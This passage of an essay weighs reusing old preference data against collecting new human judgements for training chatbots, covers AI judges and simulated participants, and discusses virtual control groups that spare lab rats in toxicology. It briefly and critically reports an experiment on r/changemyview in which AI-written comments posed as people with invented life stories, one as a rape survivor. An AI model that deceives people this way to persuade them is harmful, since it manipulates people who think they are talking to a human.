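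Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model benefits from varied examples early on and from high-quality examples later. This fits the results and makes sense, because the better of two poor answers from a weak model is still poor, whereas UltraFeedback includes responses from much stronger models. A capable model can learn less from other models' answers and more from small differences between its own.

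In these experiments, a small AI model called PairRM labelled both kinds of pair, and the benchmark also uses an AI judge, so no person judged anything. The results are evidence about whose responses to compare, but they don't show whether people need to do the comparing.

Fresh data is not always better, since a group that starts with a weak model can reasonably begin with public pairs. A group refining a strong model probably needs comparisons of that model's own responses, and will need new ones for the next model. A published dataset can be on-policy only for people working on the models that wrote its responses, so most people who download it will be using responses from someone else's model.

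### Responses that nobody was offered

A dataset has a deeper gap if an annotator was never shown the response they wanted. Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps before collecting Community Alignment.

They used two scales that researchers had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other goes from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression, which favours autonomy and diversity. Differences along these two scales stood out in a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries, where participants could describe the response they wanted if none of those offered suited them.

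For the main study, Zhang and colleagues used the YouGov survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each everyday prompt, such as "Help me talk to my mom", came with a response from each end of a scale, a balanced response, and the ordinary response of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and one from the opposite end as 0, then averaged each person's scores. Scores were similar across the countries but varied widely among people within each country.

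Next, 21 leading models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged each response against the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. On at least one scale, 59% of people leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did.

This figure probably overstates the mismatch, because it leaves out every time someone chose Llama's ordinary response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary response usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which often gave that end of the scale two of the four options. When the choices were included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but a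 significant share in every country still fell in the survival half, and opinion on the other scale stayed balanced. Many people therefore want responses that models seldom write, although many others are happy with the ones they get.

The results on candidate sets matter more to anyone building a dataset. Annotators usually see at most four responses at once. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60–80% of cases, a model's four responses did not include any traditional or survival ones. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival one. This means 85% lacked a traditional response, which is outside the reported range, and 70% lacked a survival one.

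Generating more responses is a poor remedy. Suppose each response independently has the same chance, p, of being traditional. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which makes p about 4%. To have a 60% chance of including even one traditional response, a researcher would need about 23 responses to each prompt, and no annotator is going to compare 23. Zhang and colleagues got to 60% with four. They asked a single model to write all four together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

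### Why training on PRISM's responses failed

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models could learn the missing values from existing data. They used PRISM's opening prompts to make three versions of the dataset. One had four responses to each prompt that Llama 3.3 wrote independently, one had PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 older models, and one had four deliberately varied responses from Llama 3.3. They discarded the PRISM participants' choices and had GPT-4o pick the response in each set that best expressed each of the four values.

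They trained two Llama models on each version, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the originals. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. The ranges below cover both models and three training methods.

| Value to be learned | Independent responses | PRISM's responses | Varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
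| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Zhang and colleagues sum up the last column as "around 70–90%". That is fair for traditional and survival values but too high for secular-rational ones, perhaps because the models were already so secular-rational that they could not shift much further. Describing PRISM's responses as useless is also a slight exaggeration, since survival values rose to 60–65%.

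The methods failed for related reasons:

- Imitating the chosen responses teaches a model very little if the "most traditional" of four secular responses is still secular. The model learns to write what it writes already.
- DPO needs a difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If neither is traditional, the label reflects some trivial difference, or an arbitrary pick between tied responses.
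- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, has the model write several responses and rewards those that score above the group's average. If the model never happens to write a traditional response, it can't be rewarded for one. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, some models trained on PRISM's responses began to answer "no" to almost everything.
- Prompt steering involves no training. The researchers showed the model ten chosen responses and asked it to infer the user's tastes. Ten ordinary responses reveal hardly any. Varied examples took this method to 77–86% for self-expression, but left it between 43% and 59% for the other three values.

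Using an AI judge for the labels made sense for the negative result. The judge applied one standard and also marked the final test, so the models only had to learn that standard. They mostly failed, and it's hard to see how human annotators, who disagree and make mistakes, would have got more out of the same responses. The positive result is weaker, because an 80% win rate means only that GPT-4o rated the new responses as more traditional. Nobody asked traditional people whether they liked those responses, and they might see them as caricatures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two scales and that the case for their method is less certain than the negative result.

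Relabelling the older data would not repair it. Even if 10,000 people judged PRISM's responses again, the results would reveal little about a preference for something those responses don't contain. Researchers would need to generate new responses and have people judge them.

### People whom nobody asked

Varied responses in a dataset can't make up for groups missing from the annotators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that 89% of OpenAssistant's annotators were men, with a median age of 26. Everyone who trains on OpenAssistant relies on that group's judgements, and reusing the dataset doesn't add any from older women.

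Collecting new judgements doesn't automatically reach the people earlier projects missed. Meta wanted the Community Alignment annotators to match each country's generative AI users, and ran a second wave of recruitment in late 2025 to fill gaps. In India, 69% of annotators were still men and 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff helped them over video calls. Annotators needed some English even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because Meta wrote the instructions in English and asked for explanations in English so that it could check them.

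Researchers can partly correct for a group's under-representation by giving its members more weight. But only 4% of the 1,192 Indian annotators, about 50 people, were 55 or older, and giving them more weight also makes each person's quirks affect the result more. Weighting can't make up for the lack of Indians who speak no English, because the dataset includes none.

### Validity as an ethical requirement

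These gaps are scientific problems, but research ethics has long treated bad science as an ethical problem too. In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), the bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady list scientific validity among seven requirements, along with informed consent and independent review. They argue that a study too badly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk and inconvenience for nothing, even if those people consent.

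The argument only partly applies to reuse. If a researcher draws an unsupported conclusion from HH-RLHF, no participant has taken a new risk. The harm falls on readers who believe the conclusion and on users of a chatbot whose developers acted on it. A paper that presents a few dozen Americans' judgements as what "people" want could lead a company to ignore everybody else. That seems a wrong, though a less direct one than putting a patient through a pointless trial.

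The requirement applies fully to new collection. If a company hired 3,000 people to learn about differences in values, then showed each of them four near-identical responses, it would waste their time however well it paid them. The Zurich experiment also looks poor by this standard. iAfrica reports that, in a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often posters marked their view as changed. But some of those comments included invented life stories. If a poster was persuaded by an AI posing as a rape survivor, the result doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the lie. The moderators also had doubts, because the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work.

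The duty not to burden people without need weighs against collecting new judgements. To approve a study, the Common Rule requires both that its procedures are "consistent with sound research design" and that they don't expose people to unnecessary risk. The strength of the duty depends on the task. Community Alignment's annotators compared chatbot responses for at least $28 an hour, and many people would be glad of the work. It would be odd to spare them that work if the result were a false claim about what they think. The duty is much stronger when the task involves writing or reading abuse.

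### Which claims need new people?

**Testing an algorithm.** Researchers comparing a new version of DPO with the old one should normally use public data. Both versions learn from the same pairs, so many of the label errors affect them alike, and new judgements would make the result harder to compare with earlier work. The Zephyr and Llama-3 results show that a finding from one model may not hold for another, but researchers can address this by testing more models, which requires no new human subjects.

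Researchers need new judgements if their paper claims that people prefer the new model's responses, because nobody has judged those responses yet. A small study is often enough. With 400 independent judgements, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points. At two minutes each, those judgements take about 13 hours and cost $200 at $15 an hour, so a group without the money for a vendor contract could still afford to check its main claim.

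Old preference datasets are usually the wrong source for claims about what the public wants, because even a very large one can come from a skewed sample. Researchers need people chosen to represent the public in question, and options that include what those people might want, ideally with space to write in something else, as in Zhang and colleagues' pilot. If an existing survey has already put the same question to a suitable sample, researchers can reuse it. Otherwise they can either ask people or make a smaller claim, such as "the annotators of HH-RLHF preferred longer responses", which many papers could do without losing anything.

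Studying a new kind of harm is the hardest case, because existing data is least likely to contain the answer and collecting new data is most likely to hurt someone. For example, HH-RLHF's short conversations cannot show whether chatbots with a long memory make some users dependent on them over several months.

A careful researcher would start with existing records and ask the people who look after them. r/changemyview's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who get in touch beforehand. If the records aren't enough, the researcher would then recruit volunteers who know the risks and can stop. The Zurich team was right that announcing each AI comment would have spoiled its experiment, but it could have recruited people who agreed to argue with partners who might be human or AI, without telling them which was which.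 The setting would have been less natural and the results a little less certain, but it's reasonable to accept that to avoid deceiving a forum full of people. If no acceptable design can answer a question, researchers may have to leave it unanswered.

### A small collection for a narrow purpose

Researchers can sometimes collect the new judgements they need from a small group. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a model that could reason within Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Few crowdworkers could tell a scholarly consensus from a minority view, so the team paid seven experts, who worked on the project for about a year.

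The experts wrote questions in areas from theology to medicine and saw responses from three models side by side, including the one the team planned to train. They marked each response as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If any was unacceptable, they kept the question and supplied a good response, usually by writing or editing it themselves. This produced about 2,800 good responses and 5,386 preference pairs. Sencar and colleagues say the data represents a particular framework and not the opinions of Muslims in general, so seven people could be enough.

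The researchers added the data to a much larger training mixture for a small model and tested the result on 150 new questions. The three senior experts preferred the model trained on the new answers in 51% of their verdicts and the original in 14%. Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The experts preferred the model with the pairs in 28% of verdicts and the one without them in 21%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

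This evidence has several limitations. The judges had helped design the framework, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, and just 0.04 for the comparison that tested the pairs). Training on the new answers also more than doubled the length of the model's responses, which may have won it some votes. And the new pairs made up less than 3% of the preference pairs in the mixture, so their effect may have been too small to detect.

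The experts' written answers probably justified the year's work, since no public dataset could have supplied them. The preference pairs were justified because they took almost no extra work. The experts had already marked the bad responses while looking for questions worth answering, and the team paired those responses with good ones. If the team had hired people separately to make 5,386 comparisons, the results would have done little to justify their effort.

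## Can judgements made by AI models take the place of new human ones?

AI feedback, in which an AI model labels preferences instead of a person, is far cheaper than human annotation. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.67 for a human label and puts a score based on OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $0.005. At those prices, 60,000 human labels would cost about $40,000, and the same number from the model would cost $300. Researchers also don't have to recruit anyone, ask for consent or warn people about upsetting text.

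### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used AI-labelled datasets. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, describe the first three of these steps, and people who train on the data usually add the fourth:

1. The team took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT's collection of ChatGPT conversations.
2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write a response. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that one writing style wouldn't always go with good answers.
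3. GPT-4 read the four responses together, along with written scoring guidelines. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each score.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

GPT-4 made some plain mistakes. Lee and colleagues found an example in which models had to give a short answer naming the singer of "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*. One model correctly answered "LaVern Baker" and scored 2.75. Another answered "Cher", went on to an unrelated question about a poem, and scored 3.25. Under step 4, the "Cher" response is the chosen one, and the correct response has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one.

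Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released the Nectar dataset in 2023. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of its roughly 183,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 21 pairwise comparisons, so Nectar has nearly 4 million comparisons, none of them made by human annotators.

Papers often list datasets of AI judgements beside human ones. Lee and colleagues discuss UltraFeedback under the heading "Human Preference Datasets", although they explain in the same paragraph that AI models did the ranking. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *WHEN WEAK LLMS SPEAK WITH CONFIDENCE, PREFERENCE ALIGNMENT GETS STRONGER*, compare their method with training on "Human" labels from three datasets. One is UltraFeedback, and they state in their appendix that GPT-4 scored it.

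Researchers who use only UltraFeedback can therefore present their paper as a study of human preferences when it contains none, and still truthfully state that it involved no new human subjects. Eldagla and colleagues are clearer. In their checklist, they name the two human datasets they used and add that "all remaining preference labels are synthetic".

### Do AI labels match people's?

Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, so random guessing would match a student a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time on average, so GPT-4 predicted one student's choice about as well as another student did.

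*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a higher figure, from a study in which strong AI judges agreed with people on over 80% of general chat comparisons. That figure excludes ties, which makes agreement easier, and people in the same study agreed with each other 81% of the time.

The 68.6% doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person, because anyone tends to agree more with a majority than with an individual. Suppose there are two possible answers and each person independently gives the more popular one 80% of the time. Two people then agree in

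0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

of cases. The majority of three people gives the popular answer 89.6% of the time, so a fourth person, no wiser than the rest, agrees with that majority in

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.74

of cases. A fair test compares the AI judge with a person whom the researchers have held out of the panel in the same way.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, ran this test in November 2026 on ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The best AI judge from each original study did worse overall than the held-out person. On items that divided the raters, GPT-4 models sometimes seemed to beat people, but this is partly because of how researchers select those items. If they pick items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will look inconsistent on them, and an outsider will look better by comparison. For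 code summaries, a held-out human had the same apparent advantage. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. These were software tasks, so results for chat preferences may differ, but it would be unwise to assume that newer judges match people's judgements more closely.

Agreement between AI judges and people depends heavily on the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could spot responses that broke a particular written rule. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge with five experts, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three judges with three people on the ideological slant of 200 responses.

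| Task | AI with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Better chat response (Cui and colleagues) | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| Breach of a written rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Validity of scientific answers (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*) | κ = 0.82 | κ = 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Ideological slant (*Framing the Narrative*) | r = 0.85 | r = 0.77 |

The first two rows measure agreement the same way for AI judges and people. The other two make the AI judges look better by comparison, because they measure the judges' agreement with the experts' or raters' combined verdict but people's agreement with one another individually.

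An AI judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for a human judge. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an AI judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of dementia-care dialogues. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), another matched the majority on 72.0% of comparisons between written arguments. But the second judge did at least as well as a held-out participant 84.1% of the time, so its lower score may reflect more disagreement among people on that task.

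### Mistakes that point the same way

Disagreements matter more if they are systematic. In *DSArena* (2026), people and AI judges compared data-analysis agents and disagreed on roughly a third of 500 comparisons. The AI judges more often favoured the agent that had used more tools and produced more files, while people tended to prefer faster work and reports with more figures. The two sets of votes also ranked the agents differently, so the errors didn't average out.

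Averages can hide differences between AI and human judgements. On 266 pairs, Cui and colleagues' trained model beat its rivals 67.3% of the time according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to people. Cui and colleagues call these results mostly consistent, but GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than people's on one of the three benchmarks and 15 points higher on another.

The order of the responses influences AI judges, but researchers can correct for this by randomising it. Judges also tend to favour their own writing, which randomising the order doesn't fix. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own responses against other models'.

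Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different model families matched people's judgements better than one large judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot responses, the majority vote of eight AI judges was about 3 to 5 points worse at matching people's choices than a single small judge trained on human labels.

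### Which labels train better models?

AI labels have done well as training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 datasets. Training on UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, gave the highest average score over a set of benchmarks.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
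| None (starting model) | | | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, AI version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Website visitors | 34,269 | 51.5 |

These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotation questions as well as their annotators, so comparing them does not show that GPT-4 is a better annotator than people. The two AlpacaFarm sets are the closest to a direct comparison, and there the AI labels led by only 0.7 points with twice as many samples. HelpSteer's human annotators scored separate qualities, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and their 9,270 samples did about as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530. Ivison and colleagues think that scoring separate qualities is a large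 part of UltraFeedback's success. One of their benchmarks, AlpacaEval, also uses GPT-4 as the judge, which may favour a model trained on GPT-4's ratings.

UltraFeedback has since lost first place. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., November 2025) compared five datasets on eight models and 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, a larger collection that includes UltraFeedback and gets most of its labels from AI models, beat UltraFeedback on all eight models. UltraFeedback beat the human-labelled HelpSteer2 on all eight, by about 1 to 3 points. But HelpSteer2 has fewer than 11,000 prompts, and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The comparison did not test whether people liked the models' answers.

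Djuhera and colleagues also used a separate reward model to check the recorded preferences. It agreed with only 70–80% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, and about the same share in HelpSteer2. Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, since it was also trained on preference datasets. Even so, by this measure GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback were no cleaner than people's in HelpSteer2. Training on a filtered mixture of all five datasets produced better models than training on TuluDPO, though the mixture was 30% smaller.

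Afzali and colleagues combined human and AI labels. They trained a very small model on 30% of a dataset's human labels, had it label the rest, and gave its confident labels more weight. On HH-RLHF, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way improved on its starting version in 75.2% of cases, compared with 71.1% for one trained on the human labels for the same pairs. This seems odd, because the small model's labels differed from the human ones on more than a third of pairs. The small model may have learned the annotators' general tendencies without their random errors, which would make its confident labels less noisy than the originals. Or the method may suit the reward model that did the scoring. Each result comes from a single training run.

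### Simulated participants

Some researchers go beyond labelling and ask a model to answer as a study participant. They give it either a profile, such as a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio, or a real person's past answers, and ask how that person would respond. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review the evidence that this works.

Some AI simulations have reproduced human responses well. One team interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Another team repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants and reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects.

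In the same experiments, the simulations found a significant effect up to 83% of the time where the human study had found none. That rate and the replication rate for significant effects both depend on the model. But if one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people show the effect, because it would appear about equally often whether or not they did. Simulations also tend to exaggerate the size of effects, and a model may reproduce a published result because its training data described it.

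Supporters see simulation as a way to study people who are hard to recruit, or to explore experiments that would be wrong to run, such as harsher versions of the Stanford Prison Experiment. Sparing real participants matters most in these cases, but they also have the least human data to check the simulation against, so a researcher can't tell whether its answers are right.

Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploratory work, such as finding a confusing question before real participants see it. To test a hypothesis, they prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct the model's answers. The idea carries over to preference labels. Suppose an AI judge compares chatbots A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 70% of the time. People then judge a random 400 of those prompts. They pick A 58% of the time, and the AI judge picks A on 68% of the same 400. The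 judge is 10 points too generous to A, so the corrected estimate is

70% + (58% − 68%) = 60%

Whether this saves any work depends on how often the judge and the people disagree.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 400 human judgements alone | 4.8 points |
| With an AI judge that disagrees on 15% of prompts | 3.8 points |
| With an AI judge that disagrees on 30% of prompts | 5.4 points |

With the better judge, 400 human judgements are about as informative as 650 would be without it. The worse judge adds more noise than information, though refined versions of the method avoid this loss by giving a poor judge less weight. Disagreement of around 30% is common for chat preferences, so researchers shouldn't count on needing far fewer human judgements there.

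### Is it better to leave people out?

The ethical case for AI labels is strongest for unpleasant work. Anthropic's crowdworkers worked on hostile conversations, but nobody else has to if a model can write or sort them. Cui and colleagues list reduced human labour as a benefit of their method. Annotators who wanted the work might disagree, but few would miss the most unpleasant tasks.

A dataset labelled by AI can still contain people's writing. *UltraFeedback* includes 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, and using AI rather than people to label the responses gave ShareGPT's users no more say in how their prompts were used. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on choosing response pairs, states that the UltraFeedback prompts are public and free of "sensitive or private content", but the claim about their content can only be confirmed by reading them.

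AI labels still depend on human annotators. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on the judgements of paid workers, so a GPT-4 label partly reuses their preferences. Someone who buys GPT-4 labels can find out much less about these workers than about HH-RLHF's annotators, whose approximate earnings and instructions from Anthropic are public. Afzali and colleagues also had to train their small annotator model on tens of thousands of existing labels.

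Human annotators are biased too, but AI feedback concentrates the bias. A single model scored all of UltraFeedback, and hundreds of later models may have picked up that model's quirks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to build such datasets, warns that the method may amplify the biases of prompts, annotators or judges.

The hardest objection to using AI judges is that being asked has some value of its own on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion or religion. This would remain true even if a model could perfectly predict everyone's choice between two responses. A person who is asked can reject both options, object to the question or change their mind after thinking about it, and a prediction of their choice gives them no chance to do so. The objection is weaker for the email to the professor, where it would be hard to see what anyone had lost by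 not being asked.

Developers can rightly answer that a few dozen crowdworkers never gave the public much of a say, so replacing them with GPT-4 takes little away from the public. But the public's lack of a say is a better reason to consult more people about contested values than to consult none.

### Where people are still needed

The evidence supports using AI labels to compare training algorithms, check responses against clear written rules, try out a study's design, and filter abusive text so that fewer people have to read it. These uses need a cheap, consistent judge, and mistakes in them are fairly easy to catch.

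Even then, researchers should have two people independently label a random sample and check whether the AI judge agrees with each of them about as often as they agree with each other. With 200 items, this costs around $270 at Lee and colleagues' price. The margin of error on each agreement rate is 6 or 7 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a bad judge but not to rank two good ones. Good results on one task also don't show that the judge is reliable on another. For example, a judge that spots a broken rule as reliably as a person may still prefer the wrong data-analysis report.

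Human judges are needed when a paper makes a claim about what people want, especially people in groups that earlier datasets left out. They are also needed when the same AI model supplies both the training labels and the final grades. A model trained on GPT-4's preference labels and then graded by GPT-4 could keep scoring higher while people liked it less.

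## What is the case for reusing data from animals?

Publishers often use one ethics form for medicine, biology and computer science. Springer journals, for example, have long offered authors a standard sentence saying they did no studies on human participants or animals. A paper about chatbots can therefore include this sentence even though readers would not expect it to involve such studies.

The case for reusing animal data rests almost entirely on the harm that reuse avoids. It differs from the case for reusing human data because a rat, unlike a person, cannot agree to take part, be paid or object later, and has no interest in keeping its test results private. A committee's approval of a toxicity study also differs from a parent's consent for a young child, because parents are supposed to decide in the child's interest and the study does the rat no good.

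This can make the case stronger than the case for reusing people's judgements. Many people would be glad of paid work comparing chatbots, but no rat gains from being in an experiment. In a typical four-week study, technicians give even the untreated "control" rats the liquid without the drug every day through a tube into the stomach, draw their blood, and finally kill them to examine their organs.

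### Replace, reduce, refine

William Russell and Rex Burch set out the usual framework for limiting this harm in 1959, in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. It has three principles, now called the 3Rs:

- **Replacement** means using a method that needs no conscious animal. AWI, the Animal Welfare Institute, quotes their definition, which begins "any scientific method employing non-sentient material".
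- **Reduction** means using fewer animals to get the same information. One way is to remove unwanted variation between animals, so that a smaller number gives an equally precise answer.
- **Refinement** means causing less distress to the animals that researchers still use.

Reusing data counts as replacement if old records are enough to answer the whole question, and as reduction if a new experiment is still run but uses fewer animals. It can also help with refinement, for instance when an earlier study shows that a dose is too harsh to use again.

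In *The Three Rs*, Russell recalled that nobody seemed to respond to his book with Burch until 1978. According to *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now* (Tannenbaum and Bennett, 2015), the two men wanted to improve the science as well as the treatment of the animals. By that standard, sparing an animal is not a success if the experiment then produces a wrong result.

### What the rules cover

In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act covers many warm-blooded animals but excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. A separate policy covers all live vertebrates at institutions that receive money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Both require a committee at the institution to review experiments before they start. The Act's regulations also require researchers to consider alternatives to painful procedures and to state in writing that they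 aren't needlessly repeating earlier work.

The European Union's Directive 2010/63/EU writes the 3Rs into law. It covers live vertebrates, and cephalopods such as octopuses, in any procedure that may hurt them at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. Each project needs authorisation from a public authority, which weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit. Unlike the Common Rule for human subjects, the directive applies to companies that pay for their own research.

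Analysing existing animal recordings needs no approval under either system, because both regulate what researchers do to live animals. But a researcher who asks a colleague to record from one more monkey is commissioning an experiment, which needs approval. Under the rules for people, even a downloaded file can make someone a human subject if the researcher can identify them.

### Past rats in place of new ones

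Toxicology, which tests whether drugs and chemicals are poisonous, has the clearest example of reuse that spares animals. A standard study gives three groups of animals a low, middle or high dose and compares them with a control group. With 10 male and 10 female rats in each group, the study uses 80 rats. Replacing all 20 controls with old records reduces the total to 60, or 25% fewer. Replacing half of the controls reduces it by 12.5%.

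Toxicologists call the replacements a virtual control group. They build one like this:

1. They collect the records of control animals from past studies and convert them to a common format.
2. They keep the animals that match the new study in such things as species, strain, sex, laboratory, supplier, diet and length of dosing, usually from the past five years.
3. They narrow these down to animals whose starting weight was in the same range as that of the treated animals.
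4. They draw as many as they need at random and compare the treated animals with them, using the usual statistical tests.

If too few old animals match, the laboratory has to use live controls. It can find this out before the study begins.

VICT3R, a European partnership of 37 organisations, is building a shared collection of these records. By December 2025, the collection held data on 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies, according to Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*. It is the best example of sparing animals through reuse, but only project partners can use it, under data-sharing agreements (CORDIS, *Developing and implementing VIrtual Control groups To reducE animal use*, the EU's official summary of the project).

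The European Medicines Agency's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)* (March 2026) proposes accepting virtual controls only in small early rat studies, which companies use to choose the doses for a larger study. Companies had reanalysed 28 old studies in five species, including dogs and monkeys, but the opinion relies on the eight in rats. In all eight, virtual controls led to the same estimate of the highest dose without harmful effects, although some individual findings disappeared and new ones appeared.

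Eight successes out of eight is encouraging but not conclusive. If virtual controls led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of getting all eight right (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The director of each original study, who already knew the original result, also helped decide whether the differences mattered.

The failure rate affects the animals as well as the science. Virtual controls save 20 rats in the example above, but repeating the study with live controls would take another 80. If more than one study in four had to be repeated, the repeats would use more rats than the virtual controls saved.

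According to Bringezu's *VICT3R Virtual Control Groups Towards Qualification and Regulatory Acceptance*, the agency nevertheless advised the project to aim to replace all the controls in the larger studies too, with a mixture of live and virtual controls as an intermediate step. VICT3R was still asking the US Food and Drug Administration whether it would support virtual controls even in the early studies.

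### When old controls give the wrong answer

Virtual controls can fail because of a detail that nobody recorded. Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues (2023), in *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, took a 2018 study at the drug company Bayer in which the middle and high doses had raised the calcium in rats' blood. They replaced its 10 male controls with randomly drawn controls from past studies, repeated this 500 times, and counted how often they got the original result.

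| Control group | Low dose: no effect | Middle dose: calcium raised | High dose: calcium raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All virtual, first attempt | 52% | 2% | 5% |
| All virtual, same anaesthetic | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| Half live, half virtual | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first attempt nearly always missed the effect, and in 15% of the draws the middle dose appeared to *lower* calcium, because the laboratory had changed its anaesthetic. Before 2017, it anaesthetised rats with carbon dioxide before taking blood, and their calcium averaged 2.87 millimoles per litre. After it switched to isoflurane, the average fell to 2.55. The treated rats had received isoflurane, so their raised levels of 2.64 and 2.69 looked normal or low beside the mixed group of old controls.

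The standard data format had no entry for the anaesthetic, so the researchers had to look it up in each study's report. A five-year limit on the data wouldn't have solved the problem either, since the five years before 2018 include about four years of studies that used carbon dioxide. Even when the anaesthetic matched, virtual controls gave a false alarm at the low dose in 26% of draws. A false alarm might lead a company to repeat a study or drop a useful drug. A missed effect could be worse, because human volunteers may be the next to take the drug, and too much calcium can disturb the heart.

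Dammann and colleagues looked for such shifts in VICT3R's data with a program that detects when an average changes. One shift in a liver enzyme came from a single company, whose rats had changed in body weight. But the result depends on the program's sensitivity setting. At the setting an expert on the team preferred, the 27 measurements they examined had been stable for 13 years. The stable period fell to three years at a slightly more sensitive setting, and to less than five months at the standard one. Five years is therefore a convention, and may be too long for some measurements and needlessly short for others.

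The largest of these tests came from the drug company Roche. In *Analysis of rat toxicology studies*, Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 40 studies, using 100 virtual control groups for each. They deliberately matched the animals loosely, ignoring the supplier, the laboratory and the liquid that carried the drug. They made 657 comparisons of liver enzymes between treated and control rats, and counted a virtual group as agreeing if its result fell within the original's margin of error.

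All 100 virtual groups agreed with the original in 46.9% of comparisons, at least 90 agreed in 68.5%, and none agreed in 2.6%. When agreement instead meant having the same result for statistical significance, at least 90 agreed in only 43.8%. Full agreement by the first measure rose to 76.7% when half of the controls were the original live ones, but some improvement would be expected because those animals were the same. The margins of error were also wide, because many groups had only four to six animals of each sex.

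One of the Roche studies shows that live controls can reveal a problem affecting every animal in an experiment, which old records can't. Its live female controls lost an average of 4 grams during the study, while the virtual ones gained about 20. The treated rats also grew less than expected. Something other than the drug was probably affecting all the rats, but anyone comparing the treated rats with virtual controls would have blamed the drug.

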